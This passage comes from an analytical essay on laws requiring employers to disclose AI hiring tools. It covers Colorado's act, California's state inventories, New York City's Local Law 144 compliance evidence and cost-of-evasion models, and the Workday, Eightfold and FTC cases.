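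The exclusion's effect is less clear when the vendor intends its policy to be followed and a customer ignores it. Suppose a recruiter pastes 1,000 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, against its terms, and opens only the 50 that it ranks highest. If "a person" includes the recruiter or her employer, then a person intended this use and the exclusion doesn't apply. The employer would object that, on this reading, the exclusion would exclude almost nothing. The act already covers only technology that someone uses to materially influence a decision, and anyone who does that presumably intends to. On the employer's reading, "a person" means the vendor, and the vendor's policy would release the employer from its duty to tell the applicants.

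The first reading seems better. A customer can configure software or contract for it just as a vendor can, and it would be odd if an employer could avoid a disclosure duty by citing a prohibition it was breaking. But the employer's argument is plausible enough for a firm to act on, and a rule from the attorney general could easily settle the question.

The contract and the marketing matter even more for the vendor. Colorado law requires developers to tell deployers about training data and known limitations only if they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology to influence consequential decisions. A rejected applicant can ask the employer what types of personal data the software used, but the employer only has to share what the vendor has supplied. An employer that used a chatbot against its terms might have very little to share.

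The next table shows how the vendor's materials affect each party's duties when a recruiter uses the same language model to decide which applications to open.

| Vendor's materials | Colorado: employer's notice to applicants | Colorado: vendor's information for the employer | EU: classification of the vendor's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise it for ranking applicants | Required | Required | High-risk |
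| Forbid hiring decisions in the terms, but advertise it for ranking applicants | Required | Required | High-risk |
| Present it as a general tool, with no mention of hiring and no prohibition | Required | Probably not required | Probably high-risk |
| Consistently forbid hiring decisions | Disputed | Not required | Not high-risk, but the employer may take on a developer's duties |

Prohibiting a use is weak evidence that a vendor is trying to avoid disclosure. Colorado's act also limits a developer's liability for discrimination to uses the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, so a careful vendor would include the prohibition anyway. The vendor's sales presentations and its knowledge of how customers actually use the product would be stronger evidence.

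Employers in Colorado can also argue that their system's use is on the act's list of decisions that don't count as consequential. The exclusions for advertising, marketing, search and fraud prevention apply even if the activity materially influences who gets a job, unlike the exclusion for administrative routing. An employer that avoids New York City's rules by inviting the best 50 people from résumés on file could describe this in Colorado as search, or as advertising a vacancy. The legislature probably meant search engines, but the act doesn't define "search".

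### California's first inventory found nothing

California's 2023 law AB 302 requires the state's technology department to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy. A system is high-risk if agencies use it to "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with a "legal or similarly significant effect". The statute names housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples. The definition is broad because a system only has to assist a decision, and it has no exemption for preparatory work.

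The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reported that 198 of the 204 agencies contacted had responded and that none had a high-risk system. The second claim was hard to believe because, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*, the state's prisons had used the risk-assessment tool COMPAS for at least a decade. The employment department's fraud detection system had also paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020.

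State regulations that anyone could have looked up require the corrections department to use COMPAS, so the agencies were hardly hiding these systems. The department seems to have known it had the software but not to have classed it as high-risk.

The guidance may have contributed. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*, a list of questions and answers for agencies, refers anyone who needs help interpreting the statute to their own lawyers. A lawyer would have left out unemployment benefits if they took the six named areas as a complete list, and COMPAS if they thought a score doesn't "assist" when staff can override it. Both readings are poor, but a busy lawyer could have adopted either in good faith.

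Omitting the California Static Risk Assessment is harder to excuse. It uses people's criminal records and other fixed facts to predict whether they will be arrested for another felony. Prisoners with the highest score, 5, can't join the state's community reentry programs. The corrections department can't change an automated score, and a prisoner who wants to contest one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history.

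### Six systems in the second inventory

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, released in June 2026, lists six systems in use.

| System | Agency | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | A prisoner's rehabilitation plan |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Access to programs and the level of parole supervision |
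| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Sanctions for parole violations, and whether to end someone's parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Whether a student cheated in an exam |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | California State University | Whether a student submitted AI-written work |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment Development Department | Whether to ask a benefits claimant for more information |

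The inventory also includes a tool under development that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and a discontinued trial at one university campus. The trial used a customized chatbot to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. The university classed this use as high-risk, though it resembles the eligibility checks that the US Chamber of Commerce wants Colorado to exempt.

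CalMatters attributes the longer list to closer questioning of agencies by the technology department. That can be only part of the explanation, because the department describes interviewing only agencies that had already reported a system. Its questions could confirm or remove an entry, but they couldn't uncover a system at an agency that had reported none. Ten agencies initially reported something, and the other 165 that answered the survey apparently weren't interviewed, so six is better treated as a minimum than as a full count. Press coverage of the first inventory may have contributed as much to the longer list as the interviews did, and agencies' lawyers also had another year to read the statute.

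The department has not made clear whether the statute covers areas beyond the six it names. It remarks that those six do not include others that a system might affect, such as tax. But the statute introduces them with the word "including", and the department accepted two areas that the statute does not name, unemployment insurance and the regulation of cannabis businesses. An agency that uses software to choose which tax returns to audit could take the remark as permission to report nothing.

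### The seven systems that agencies withdrew

Six agencies reported seven further systems as high-risk and then withdrew the reports. All six said that their systems had no material impact on any natural person and did not produce the kind of simplified output that the statute covers. The California Department of Technology agreed with every withdrawal and published the agencies' reasons.

| System and agency | Agency's more specific reason | Assessment |
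|---|---|---|
| Traffic Mobility Insights, Department of Transportation (Caltrans) | It informs broad transportation research | Convincing |
| Vulnerable Roadside Users, Caltrans | It informs broad transportation research | Convincing |
| SentinelOne, Institute for Regenerative Medicine | It is a cybersecurity tool | Convincing, since the statute excludes firewalls and antivirus software |
| Avigilon Control Center, California Science Center | Staff have disabled the automated decision features | Convincing while they stay disabled |
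| Legislative Bill Analysis, Department of Finance | None | Plausible |
| Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling, Department of Rehabilitation | It only compiles data | Doubtful |
| Funding Portal, Department of Health Care Access and Information | It determines eligibility without AI, machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics | Possible, but not because the stakes are low |

Most of these withdrawals seem to correct excessive caution. A list of high-risk systems would be less useful if it included traffic research and network security, which is a fair argument for having a stakes test. The bill analysis tool is a slightly harder case because a bill can affect millions of people, but the tool doesn't help make decisions about individual people.

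The Department of Rehabilitation's explanation is the weakest. The statute excludes a "compilation of data", but a system with "modeling" in its name presumably does more than compile data. The department helps people with disabilities find work, so a model of their cases could affect who gets help. It could also only produce forecasts for managers, and the published reason is too short to show which it does.

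The funding portal's explanation is odd in a different way, because the agency refers to "determining eligibility" but maintains that the portal materially affects no natural person. Both could be true if only organizations apply for the money. Otherwise, the withdrawal depends on the portal using fixed rules instead of statistics, which would leave a rejected applicant no better off. These two agencies are also the only ones that don't mention consulting the technology department in their statements.

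Caltrans wrote that Traffic Mobility Insights does not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions, although the statute requires only that a system assist them. Adding "substantially" makes no difference for traffic research. Under the same standard, however, the corrections department could have argued that COMPAS gives staff only modest assistance because they may override the plan it recommends.

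### Applying the evidence to firms

The federal government's test is closer to the one Caltrans used. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, classes AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. California's corrections department trains staff never to treat a COMPAS score as the only factor, and the employment department describes its fraud software's output as one factor among many. A federal agency could argue that neither is a principal basis for a decision, but both systems are on California's list because they assist in making decisions.

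A register of products can also miss uses that nobody planned. CalMatters notes that California's inventory leaves out Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees that can draft documents and research policy. The omission is probably correct for those tasks. But the state's guidance classes generative AI as high-risk when it ranks job applications and staff rely on the ranking. If an employee used a general-purpose assistant this way, that use would belong in the inventory, even if the product as the state describes it does not.

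California's experience shows that self-assessment can fail badly even when nobody stands to profit from a wrong answer. AB 302 required agencies to list their systems, and those that did faced little more than paperwork and public attention. A private employer has a stronger reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply, because admitting that its software is covered may mean paying for an audit or explaining itself to rejected applicants. But employers can also face penalties for a wrong conclusion, and large ones can afford specialist lawyers. The inventory therefore can't be used to estimate how many private employers fail to disclose.

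The state's mistake was also much easier to catch than a firm's would be. Public regulations and a legislative report had already documented some of the missing systems, whereas an employer's ranking software may not appear in any public record. California's agencies also had to respond even if they had nothing to report, so their first answer was on file for reporters to question, but a Colorado employer that reaches the same conclusion doesn't have to file anything.

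## How few firms disclose and what the numbers can show

An employer that decides a disclosure law doesn't cover its software normally tells nobody, so outsiders can only count the disclosures that other employers have made. Most of the evidence comes from New York, where the city has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. That law requires employers to publish bias audits and notify applicants. Researchers have found few disclosures under it, and employers made none on the state's layoff form in its first year. It is much harder to tell how many of the employers that disclosed nothing should have disclosed something.

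### The search of 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the city's two disclosures as job seekers would. *Null Compliance* (2024), the study based on their search, covers 391 employers. Eighteen had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Eleven had posted both, so 371 had apparently posted neither.

The researchers drew these employers at random from a list of 511, mostly organizations that had recently hired Cornell graduates. After an hour-long training session, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked what the students flagged, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed. The replies revealed two more audits.

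The count of notices is a minimum, because an employer may send its notice directly to applicants and the students never applied for a job. The missing audits are stronger evidence, since an employer has to put a summary of its audit on its website. Students could still overlook one, because employers put these documents in page footers, drop-down menus and downloadable files. But an applicant is unlikely to find an audit that a trained searcher can't find in half an hour.

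The 5% rate for audits is probably too high for employers of this kind. The list used for the sample included employers from an earlier pilot search, which had found 14 with published audits. About three quarters of the list ended up in the sample, so ten or eleven of the 18 audits probably came from employers the researchers already knew had one. Without those employers, the rate would be about 2%.

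### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

The researchers call a missing disclosure "null compliance" when outsiders can't interpret it because they don't know whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may not use a covered tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers to keep private. It may also have complied by emailing its notices or posting the documents somewhere obscure.

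Of the employers that decided the law didn't cover their tools, some relabeled them and others honestly doubted that the law applied. The search can't distinguish the two groups or show how many employers made that decision. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did.

Surveys show that many employers use AI in hiring, but not how many the city's 2023 rule covers, because the rule excludes scores that don't count heavily enough in the decision. Most of the 391 employers could have used scoring software without being required to have it audited.

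Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They had evidently heard of the law by then, which narrows the explanations a little. But that answer could come from an employer that had no scoring software, was honestly unsure whether the law applied, had relabeled its tool, or was lying. Employers knowingly breaking the law also had good reason not to reply, so these 26 can't be treated as representative of the rest.

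One employer replied that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. If so, it does not have to give notice there. The researchers see this as one way the law may be working, by making employers ask whether they need the software. A fall in disclosures therefore may not mean that evasion is growing.

Several other employers had posted statements that they did not use such tools or did not rely on them *solely*. Not relying solely on a tool doesn't exempt an employer, because the rule also covers a score that outweighs everything else. These employers may have misread the rule or chosen the most convenient reading. Another employer also defended a label, arguing in a long disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT, but it published a full audit that applicants could read.

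### Why the published audits look so good

The 18 employers had posted 13 different audits, since some used the same vendor's report. The audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Either the tools treat groups fairly evenly or employers with worse results are keeping them private.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many, perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8 for some group. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The students' search also missed one audit because the employer had taken it down. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, but the employer may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in the city.

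The count of nine low ratios may also make the tools look better than they are. The average audit contains about 30 ratios, so a tool that treats one group badly can still have 29 good ones. Counting ratios therefore gives a lower failure rate than counting tools with at least one bad result. The audits also left out about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, which the city's rules allow. Most of those groups were indigenous.

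An employer that paid for an audit and hid it can hardly claim it never thought the law applied. If the auditors' accounts are accurate, some of the employers that disclose nothing are knowingly breaking the law. The interviews can't show how many, because auditors only meet employers that hire them.

### What the state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits.

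The 17 are possible violations, and several could belong to one company, so they don't show that about half of employers break the law. More importantly, Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. These companies had a tool, knew about the law and at least acted as if it applied to them. Their mistakes involved such things as the auditor's independence, the data and where they posted the results, so we can't use them to explain why other employers published nothing.

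The comparison is more useful for judging the inspectors. If all 17 problems were real and included the one the city found, the department had caught about 6% of the violations in documents it had already collected. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The department was supposed to find violators mainly through complaints, but it received very few, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt describe one caller who was told to complain to the employer.

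The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had received few complaints, but that means little when most of the test callers could not get a complaint through. The department had also done little to tell people about the law. The roundtables listed on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page all took place in May 2023, before enforcement began.

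*Null Compliance* attributes some of this passivity to the law, arguing that it gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department could have looked for violators itself but rarely did. The Comptroller's view seems better supported, because the law does not require a complaint to bring a case.

### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified.

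The promised improvements would therefore mostly affect employers that had already published an audit or attracted a complaint, and would probably change little for an employer that had quietly relabeled its tool.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine has also emphasized enforcing existing laws. The added resources and the emphasis on enforcement make it more feasible to inspect employers that disclose nothing, but the department would have to reverse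 its earlier refusal to look for them.

### The layoff form

New York State's layoff form avoids one weakness of the city's law, because every employer that files it sees the question about automation. According to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are*, an employer planning a mass layoff files the form at least 90 days ahead. If it ticks the automation box, it sees a second screen with a question about whether the technology was AI or something else.

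More than 160 companies had filed by about spring 2026, and none had ticked the automation box. If every company answered accurately and the 160 were a random sample of layoffs, zero out of 160 would mean, with 95% confidence, that automation contributed to fewer than about 2% of such layoffs. That seems low for a question that covers every kind of automation, including warehouse robots and self-service tills. But many layoffs follow a lost contract or a closed site, and a manager may not think of software as a cause if it only made some of the work unnecessary.

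An employer can't easily claim that it had never heard of the question on the form, so the form rules out one explanation that the Cornell search could not. But the form still doesn't distinguish honest doubt, relabeling and deliberate silence from layoffs that had nothing to do with automation. An employer that skipped the question also leaves the same empty box as one that considered it and decided the answer was no.

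Connecticut's newer rule may reduce that ambiguity. Employers there must disclose in writing whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). If the state requires a yes or no answer, an employer that wants to hide AI's role will have to lie in writing, which is riskier than leaving a box empty. But the rule is only two months old, and Connecticut is small, so it will need longer than New York to collect a useful number of notices.

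A better test would compare each form with what the same company told its investors. If a company tells investors that AI let it cut 500 jobs but reports no automation to the state, it should explain the difference. The report to the state might still be the accurate one. Investors often like to hear about AI, so companies have a reason to claim they use more of it than they do, a practice called AI washing.

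### What disclosure costs in trust

Employers may also keep quiet because they expect people to think less of them, and experiments suggest that they are right. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report thirteen experiments on trust in people and organizations that used AI for their work, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed their AI use than in those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use.

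Most of those experiments concerned people who used AI to do their own work, rather than employers who used it to screen applicants. Florian Keppeler's *No Thanks, Dear AI!* (2024) describes a more similar case, a field experiment in which a public employer approached 2,000 potential candidates. Those who learned that the employer used AI showed less interest in the job. People who have already decided to apply might be harder to put off than people an employer contacts unprompted.

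Losing these candidates hurts the employer, but Local Law 144 is partly meant to let applicants avoid tools they distrust. The loss is less welcome if it falls mainly on the people the law is meant to protect. *Null Compliance* cites earlier research in which equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. Notices about software may not have the same effect, but employers and regulators could easily test whether they do.

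The experiments also suggest why an employer may prefer to wait for others to disclose first. If only one employer in a city posts a notice, applicants who dislike AI can apply to its competitors, some of which may use the same software without saying so. Those applicants would have fewer alternatives if every employer with such software posted a notice. Relabeling therefore puts employers that disclose at a disadvantage.

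Exposure damages trust more than voluntary disclosure does, but that is a reason to disclose only if exposure is reasonably likely. If an employer would lose three times as much trust from exposure as from voluntary disclosure, it still loses less on average by staying silent when the chance of exposure is below one in three.

### When silence is cheaper than disclosure

The same reasoning applies to fines. Let C be everything that disclosing costs an employer in a year, p the chance that the city catches it and imposes a fine, and F the fine. An employer that cares only about money will stay silent if

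C > p × F

The New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the bill that became Local Law 144, sets the fines. A first violation costs up to $500, as does any other violation on the same day, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation. An employer that used one every day for a year would owe at most $500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500, apparently by applying the $1,500 maximum to the first day too.

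Total penalties can exceed both figures, because each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants in the running example live in the city and receive no notice. Those 600 violations could bring $300,000 in penalties if they all fell on the day of the first violation, or $900,000 if they all came on later days.

Suppose disclosure costs an employer $50,000 a year, a hypothetical figure that covers the audit, the notices, lost applicants and the risk that someone uses the audit in a discrimination lawsuit. If the city would fine the employer $546,500 for a year of daily use, not disclosing is cheaper unless the chance of a fine is above 9.1%. If the city charged only the $500 minimum for each day after the first, the fines would total about $182,000 and the chance would have to exceed 27%.

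The real chance of a fine was probably far lower during the period the Comptroller reviewed. The department had inspected employers that published audits, so an employer that published nothing mainly had to worry about complaints. Suppose there was a 4% chance each year that someone would call the city about such an employer, that a quarter of these calls reached the department, and that half of those led to a fine. The chance of a fine would then be 0.5% a year, and an audit could easily cost more than the expected fine of about $2,700.

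An employer can also relabel its tool. Suppose a legal memo and a new description of the tool cost $5,000, and that if the city finds the tool, it would then have only a 40% chance of proving that the law covers it. The next table compares the expected annual costs, excluding fines for missing notices.

| Chance that the city finds the tool | Stay silent | Relabel | Disclose | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
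| 1% | $5,465 | $7,186 | $50,000 | Stay silent |
| 5% | $27,325 | $15,930 | $50,000 | Relabel |
| 20% | $109,300 | $48,720 | $50,000 | Relabel |
| 25% | $136,625 | $59,650 | $50,000 | Disclose |

The option to relabel raises the chance of detection at which this employer would disclose from 9.1% to 20.6%. If better inspection raises that chance above about 1.5% but not above 20.6%, the employer stops ignoring the law and instead argues that it doesn't apply. If the new description really does put the tool outside the law, the city can't win, so relabeling costs $5,000 however many inspectors the city hires and however large the fines are.

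Some employers would spend less by dropping the software than by disclosing it. At five minutes each, the 950 applications the recruiter now leaves unopened would take about 79 hours to read. If her time costs $50 an hour, that is roughly $4,000 for each round of hiring. An employer with ten such rounds a year would spend about $40,000, which is less than the assumed cost of disclosure. An employer with twenty would spend about $79,000 and would rather keep the software.

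The calculation leaves out a lot. Many firms obey laws without working out the odds, and some publish audits they may not owe because their lawyers are cautious or because a good result impresses clients. The risk of disclosure also depends on what the audit finds. An employer whose ratios are all above 0.9 has little to fear from publishing them, while one with a ratio of 0.6 may worry much more about a discrimination lawsuit than the city's fines. This is consistent with how few published audits show bad results.

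### A study that could isolate relabeling

To identify relabeling, researchers would have to show that an employer changed its description of a tool because of the law, while the tool's effect on applicants stayed the same. None of the existing counts shows this, because none involved examining the software.

The city could start by choosing 200 employers at random, including some that have disclosed nothing, and requiring each to say what hiring software it uses and how. If 30% of them had relabeled a tool, the true share would likely be within about six percentage points of that figure. The department's review of 32 companies couldn't have produced such an estimate, even if its inspectors had made no mistakes, because it left out employers that had disclosed nothing.

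For each tool, investigators could then compare contracts, sales material and settings from before and after the law took effect. They would also need a comparison group, such as the same vendor's customers in a city with no similar law. If the vendor began to call its ranking tool an "organizer" only in New York, the law is the likely reason. To check whether the tool had changed, investigators could run 1,000 old applications through both versions. If both put the same 50 people at the top and the recruiter still opens only those 50, the employer has changed only the description.

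Honest doubt is harder to detect from documents, but an experiment could estimate how common it is. The city could randomly assign 300 silent employers to three groups of 100. The first would get no letter, the second a letter explaining with examples which tools the law covers, and the third the same letter plus notice of an inspection. Suppose 2, 10 and 25 employers in these groups then published audits. About eight in every hundred would have published because of the guidance, and they were probably in honest doubt. Another fifteen would have published because of the prospect of an inspection, and they probably knew or suspected that they owed an audit.

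The other 75 employers in the last group might have no scoring software, might have stopped using it, or might have relabeled it and be confident that the label would be accepted. Inspectors would have to find out which explanation applies to each employer. They should look at settings from before the letters went out, since some employers might respond to clear guidance by relabeling more carefully.

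New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) already requires a study of hiring and other algorithmic tools, but only of their impact on employees. The department's new research division would be better placed to run the experiment, because outside researchers can't compel employers to give them their settings.

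## How courts and regulators look past the label

A description that keeps software outside a disclosure law may not help the firm under other laws. American statutes on discrimination and credit reporting are decades older than AI hiring tools and don't mention AI, so a firm gains little under them by relabeling its product. Consumer protection law also prohibits misleading statements, including those about software. A firm that plays down its software to a regulator may have to explain what it told its customers.

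### Workday and the discrimination laws

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday argued that federal discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, and that it only sells software.

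Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defense in July 2024. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) notes that the statutes define an employer to include its agents. A vendor can be an agent if employers have given it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses people or a program to do so. Lin wrote that an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could gut discrimination law.

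At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer unaware of the design could not be liable for intentional discrimination, which meant that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin relied partly on Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

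The judge also relied on the timing of one rejection. Mobley applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which made it plausible that no person had read his application. This was good evidence, but a vendor could remove it by holding all rejections until 9 a.m. the next day. An applicant whose employer is not required to give her notice may have little other evidence.

Old statutes also apply only under certain conditions, and Mobley failed to meet one of them. Lin dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because an agency finds candidates for employers and Workday only screened people who had already applied. That distinction could hurt the vendor in the earlier example, where software picks the best 50 people from résumés on file and invites them to apply. The employer avoids New York City's audit because nobody has applied yet, but the vendor is much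 closer to finding candidates. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those about the tools' unequal effects.

### Whose criteria rejected the applicant

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley's age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. Workday objected that it "does not offer employment recommendations" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). One disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, rates the match between an applicant's skills and the job as strong, good, fair or low. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Lin thought a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire. Workday's objection was again about the tool's role, but at this stage of the case the court looked at what an employer would do with the score rather than what Workday called it.

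The group could be very large. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that court filings put the number of applications rejected through Workday's software at about 1.1 billion. But the group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI because an employer had switched it on. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that it leaves out applicants whom the software screened solely on criteria the employer chose, because Workday is then no different from a company that makes spreadsheet software.

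A vendor therefore has a reason to describe its tool as carrying out the customer's wishes. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applications for five openings turns its fitted regression into the five-line checklist and types the points into a vendor's software. The vendor can say that the employer chose the criteria. In a discrimination case, this only shifts responsibility to the employer, which answers for its own selection rules whether a model, a checklist or a clerk applies them. Under New York City's disclosure law, the same change might mean nobody has to give notice.

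Mobley's case depends on a feature common to the screening for more than 100 jobs at many different employers. If only each employer's settings counted, applicants like him would need to bring separate cases, each over far fewer rejections. Judge Lin has not decided whether any disparity came from Workday's algorithms or from employers' preferences.

On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for people who live and applied outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. On November 10 it filed its opposition to a full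 class action, and the court will consider the issue on March 9, 2027. Mobley and the three applicants who joined him have not yet proved any of their claims.

Even a successful lawsuit may reveal less than a disclosure law would. The court told the parties to plan how Workday would produce a list of customers that had enabled some of its AI features, which applicants did not have before. But it refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data and held that Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match were privileged because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice. By contrast, Local Law 144 requires the employers it covers to publish their bias test results.

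### Eightfold and the credit reporting law

Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in January 2026 in a case more directly about disclosure. Eightfold's software gives applicants a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The plaintiffs argue that the score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law that also regulates background checks on job applicants.

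If they are right, applicants already have stronger rights than Colorado's new act will give them. The FCRA requires an employer to tell an applicant about the report in a separate document and get her permission before obtaining it. If the employer plans to reject her because of the report, it must first give her a copy. She can then dispute any errors. An agency that sells such reports must have the employer certify that it follows these rules.

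The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer report broadly, as any communication of information by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, among other things, and is meant to help decide eligibility for credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to others. Neither definition depends on the technology used. The job seekers' lawyers, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, write in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that there is "no AI-exemption".

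ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that Congress passed the FCRA long before algorithmic hiring existed. But the complaint quotes a speaker in the congressional debates who worried that computers would reduce people to "impersonal 'blips'" and make them unemployable. Congress had evidently considered computerized judgments of people, though not predictions of job performance.

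Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that it is not a consumer reporting agency and that employers build its software into their own systems for internal use. The National Law Review also quotes Eightfold as saying that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers".

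The case will probably depend on where the data came from. If Eightfold's software only compares an applicant's résumé with the job description, it does something the employer could do itself, and Eightfold's description seems fair. But the complaint, citing Eightfold's privacy policy, alleges that the company builds profiles with data from LinkedIn, GitHub and similar sites. It also cites marketing that says the platform learns from more than 1.5 billion data points. An employer that buys a score based on that material gets information the applicant didn't provide.

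The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view in 2024. It said in guidance that a company selling hiring scores could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it used data from other customers or public sources, even if it collected the data only to train its algorithm. The bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025, according to the technology news site Built In. The withdrawal deprives the job seekers of useful support but does not change the statute's definitions.

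The FCRA regulates reports from third parties, so this theory would not cover an employer that builds its own scoring software from its own records. The SCHUFA case involved the reverse gap, in which the outside scoring firm tried to avoid explaining its scores by arguing that the bank made the decision.

Lawyers are willing to test the theory because the damages could be large. The FCRA provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, and applicants don't have to show that the score was biased or even wrong. A vendor that scored the running example's 1,000 applicants without following the rules could owe between $100,000 and $1 million for one round of hiring. The case has since moved to federal court. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) described it as still at the pleading stage on April 29, so no court had endorsed the theory by then.

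### When denying automation is a false statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The test depends on what consumers would understand, so a firm can break the law even if its wording is technically defensible.

Everalbum, a photo storage app, is a clear example of hidden automation. Between July 2018 and April 2019, the company told users that it would use facial recognition on their photos only if they turned it on. According to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the face data it had collected without consent and the algorithms it had developed from users' photos. It paid no fine, but losing the algorithms may well have hurt the company more than a modest fine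 would have.

A dispute over hiring software was closer to relabeling. In November 2019 the privacy group EPIC complained to the FTC about HireVue, whose software assessed job applicants from video interviews. HireVue denied using facial recognition, but its software analyzed applicants' faces, and EPIC considered the denial deceptive. HireVue could reasonably reply that recognition means identifying a person, and that it only examined expressions. But a worried applicant probably wants to know whether software is judging her face, and the denial would wrongly reassure her. The FTC had announced no case by January 2021, when HireVue said it had dropped the facial analysis.

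The employer with 1,000 applications could get into similar trouble through its careers page. "A member of our team reads every application" would be false for the 950 that nobody opened. "Our recruiters make all hiring decisions" is harder to judge, because a recruiter did choose the five people hired, but most applicants would take the sentence to mean that a person had considered them. The employer might do better to delete the page, since deception law rarely requires a firm to volunteer information and punishes half-truths much more readily than silence.

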